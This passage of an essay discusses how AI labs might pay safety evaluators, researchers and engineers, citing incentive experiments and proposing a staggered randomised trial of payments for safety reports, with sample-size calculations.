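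Bonuses may also make conversations with supervisors less useful. Alfitian and colleagues cite an experiment in which a profit bonus for store managers did no harm alone but undermined the value of their regular discussions with supervisors. If a safety review also decides a researcher's bonus, she has a reason to present her work favourably when she should be discussing what went wrong. Careful wording won't remove that incentive, so the lab should hold the safety review and the bonus discussion separately or drop the bonus.

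### Pay for exploratory work

Some safety research involves looking for dangers that nobody has described, and most attempts will fail. Ederer and Manso (2013) studied a similar problem in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* by having people run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a location and recipe that made a reasonable profit. Another location was better but needed a very different recipe, so participants usually had to accept some poor rounds to discover this.

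| How participants earned money | Share who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 80% |
| As in the row above, but the game ended after 10 rounds if early profits were low | 45% |
| As in the row above, with compensation if the game ended early | 65% |

People who earned a share of all the profits mostly adjusted the old recipe, because exploring cost them money. A fixed wage removed that cost but gave them less reason to be thorough. In the fixed-wage group, 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last 10 rounds. The threat of having the experiment end early removed most of the benefit of delayed rewards, and compensation for an early end restored some of it.

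This is fairly strong evidence about a simple game, although the gap between the fixed wage and the full profit share could be due to chance. Huang (2025) registered a repeat of the experiment in China and the United States as *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, and it was still under way in March 2026.

The main objection to applying Ederer and Manso's experiment to safety staff is that its game produces a measurable profit, while a safety researcher may finish three years of work with results that experts can't agree how to value. Ederer and Manso suggest that companies could use share grants that grow with an employee's time at the firm, regardless of performance. At an AI lab, failed experiments wouldn't reduce a researcher's grant, but the researcher would also have a larger financial stake in launches.

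### Teams, shares and what to count

For three other choices, most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of bonuses, share options and workplace injuries.

| Choice | Evidence | Strength | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or individual reward | Englmaier and colleagues found that team bonuses helped; Cala and colleagues found no clear difference between group and individual rewards | Good evidence that team bonuses can work, weak evidence that they work better than individual ones | With a team bonus for few incidents, one honest report costs everyone money |
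| Cash or equity | Companies that granted more options while publishing false accounts faced fewer whistleblower allegations | Moderate, because other differences between companies could explain the pattern | Colleagues may take an evaluator less seriously if she has no shares to lose |
| Reward for reporting or for results | In Hinze's study, injury rates were lower with rewards for safe actions but not with rewards for low injury rates | Weak, because it is a single study | Staff may file trivial reports |

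Given these objections, a lab could compromise by rewarding a team for investigating reports thoroughly, whatever the team finds. A colleague who reports a problem would then help the team earn its bonus.

### Three pay packages

The right incentive design depends on what a person does, so it could differ for an evaluator, an interpretability researcher and a product engineer at the same lab.

The evaluator tests models for dangerous capabilities and can delay a launch. The lab pays her $850,000 a year in cash, about what colleagues at her level earn in cash and shares combined, so a delay doesn't cost her money. She gets no bonus for launches or for delays, since either could bias her judgement. If the lab dismisses her within a year of recommending a delay, it owes her another year's salary. Like the compensation in the lemonade game, this payment reduces how much she could lose by taking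 a risk.

If a lab replaces a safety evaluator's shares with cash, it could test the change by having outside evaluators judge the same evidence she does. If she is consistently more lenient than they are about the most valuable launches, commercial pressure is still influencing her. If managers overrule her more often than they overruled evaluators who owned shares, the switch to cash may have reduced her authority. The lab should then require managers to give written reasons for overruling her before it considers giving her shares again.

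The interpretability researcher studies how models work internally and may go a year without a useful result. She has a fixed salary and a three-year appointment, which the lab can't end over a failed project, so she can attempt difficult problems. She controls her own computing budget because she knows better than her managers which experiments are worth running. At the end of the third year, outside experts review her work, including well-documented failures, and can award her a bonus of up to 20% of a year's salary. This gives her a reason to be thorough without tying her pay to each month's results.

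A safety researcher can hold ordinary shares as long as her work doesn't directly influence launches. If the lab starts using her findings to decide whether a model is safe, she should move to the terms used for evaluators. Her incentive package is failing if she switches to small, predictable projects as her review approaches, in which case the lab could lengthen her appointment. It is also failing if colleagues can't learn anything from her records of failed experiments, and the lab could then ask for short written accounts of what she tried.

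The product engineer builds features for customers and comes across safety problems by chance. He keeps his ordinary salary and shares, because safety is a small part of his job. When he documents a problem, his manager extends his deadline by the time it took, so that reporting doesn't put him behind schedule. The safety team thanks him and tells him within two weeks what it has done, so that he can see reporting has a purpose. If he wants to help fix the problem, he can take a week away from his normal work.

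He gets no cash for each report at first, because reporting is part of everyone's duty and paying people for a duty can weaken it, as the supermarket bonus shows. The package is failing if automated monitors keep finding problems in his product that he must have seen but didn't report. It may also be failing if he reports once and never again. The lab should then find out whether he was too busy, expected no response or feared annoying his manager before concluding that he needs to be paid for reports.

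### A test that a lab could run

The evidence for these packages comes from other settings, so a lab should test the parts it is least sure about. For example, to decide whether to pay $5,000 for each valid safety report, it could introduce the payment in some teams before others, in random order, and end it after two quarters.

| Quarter | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
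| 1 | No payment | No payment | No payment | No payment |
| 2 | Payment | No payment | No payment | No payment |
| 3 | Payment | Payment | No payment | No payment |
| 4 | Ended | Payment | Payment | No payment |
| 5 | Ended | Ended | Payment | No payment |
| 6 | Ended | Ended | Ended | Payment, if the results so far are good |

The lab would compare teams within the same quarter, because a major launch can increase reports across all teams. Quarters 4 and 5 are the most informative about crowding out. If people in group A then report less than those in group D, who have never received the payment, the scheme has probably done some lasting damage.

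Before the first quarter, the lab should publish an analysis plan that specifies the main outcome, such as the share of people who file at least one valid report in a quarter. Registering the experiment without such a plan isn't enough. The lecture slides *Replications and Crowd Research* (Wang, 2026) cite findings that 44% of registered trials in 15 economics journals had no analysis plan, and that registration reduced selective reporting of results only when there was one.

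Reviewers who don't know which teams receive incentive payments should decide whether a report is valid. The test should also measure how severe the reported problems are, how many hours reviewers spend on reports, and how much safety work people do that earns no incentive payment. Otherwise the lab could mistake a large number of minor reports for success.

To measure motives, an outside organisation could survey staff before, during and after the payment. It could ask whether they would feel guilty about ignoring a hazard, much as Alfitian and colleagues asked apprentices about absence. Because answering a survey takes little effort, it could also invite staff to spend an unpaid hour checking a model for flaws and count how many accept. This resembles the donation choice in Zambia but asks for time, which well-paid staff may value more than a small sum. The organisation should give the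 lab only averages for large groups, since managers could easily guess who said what in a team of eight.

Even if the lab introduces the payment to teams at different times, staff who expect it next quarter might hold back reports until then. The lab could keep the start dates secret and check whether reports fall just before each group starts. Teams also talk to each other, and those without the payment might report less out of resentment, which would make the payment look more effective than it is. When each group starts, the lab should also announce when its payments will end, to limit disappointment.

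The test could also do harm, as the supermarket bonus did, so the plan should specify how large a fall in reporting would end the test early. The lab would be wise to leave out evaluators who can delay launches, because the risk of making them less willing to speak up is too great to take in an experiment.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose 30% of staff file a valid report in a quarter without the payment, and the lab wants to detect a rise to 40%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, which means that it would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. In a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is

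    (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The lab needs about 355 people per group, or 710 in total. A slightly more conservative formula gives 356 per group.

That calculation treats each person as independent, but people on the same team share a manager and tend to behave alike. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a team and ρ measures how similar teammates are. A ρ of 0 means that they are no more alike than people from different teams, and a ρ of 1 means that they all behave identically. For teams of eight:

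| Similarity within teams (ρ) | Multiplier | People per group | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 355 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 480 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 604 | 76 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 852 | 107 |

The staggered design would need somewhat different numbers because it measures the same teams repeatedly but has fewer of them on each schedule. The simple calculation is still a reasonable first guide.

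A lab with thousands of employees might be able to run the test on its product engineers, but not on a small safety team. With 100 safety staff, 50 in each group, it would have only about an 18% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, even before allowing for similarity within teams. For an 80% chance, the payment would have to raise the share to about 57%. Failing to detect a rise would therefore be weak evidence that the payment didn't work.

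Lasting damage would be even harder to detect if it were small. To find a fall from 30% to 25% after the payment ended, the lab would need about 1,250 people per group, again before allowing for teams. It would need even more people to learn whether the most committed staff reacted differently from everyone else.

Labs could reach these numbers by pooling their data. With a ρ of 0.05, the test needs about 960 people, which eight labs with 120 safety staff each could provide. Each lab would randomise its own teams so that differences between companies didn't distort the comparison, and all labs would use the same payment and the same definition of a valid report. They would have to share only each team's size and how many members had reported something, not what the reports contained.

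Labs may still hesitate, since a low reporting rate could embarrass them and a high one could alarm customers. An independent organisation could hold the figures and publish the combined result without naming companies. The labs should agree to publication before they see the data, because otherwise those with bad results might withdraw. An average can also hide differences between labs, since a payment might help only where managers act on reports.
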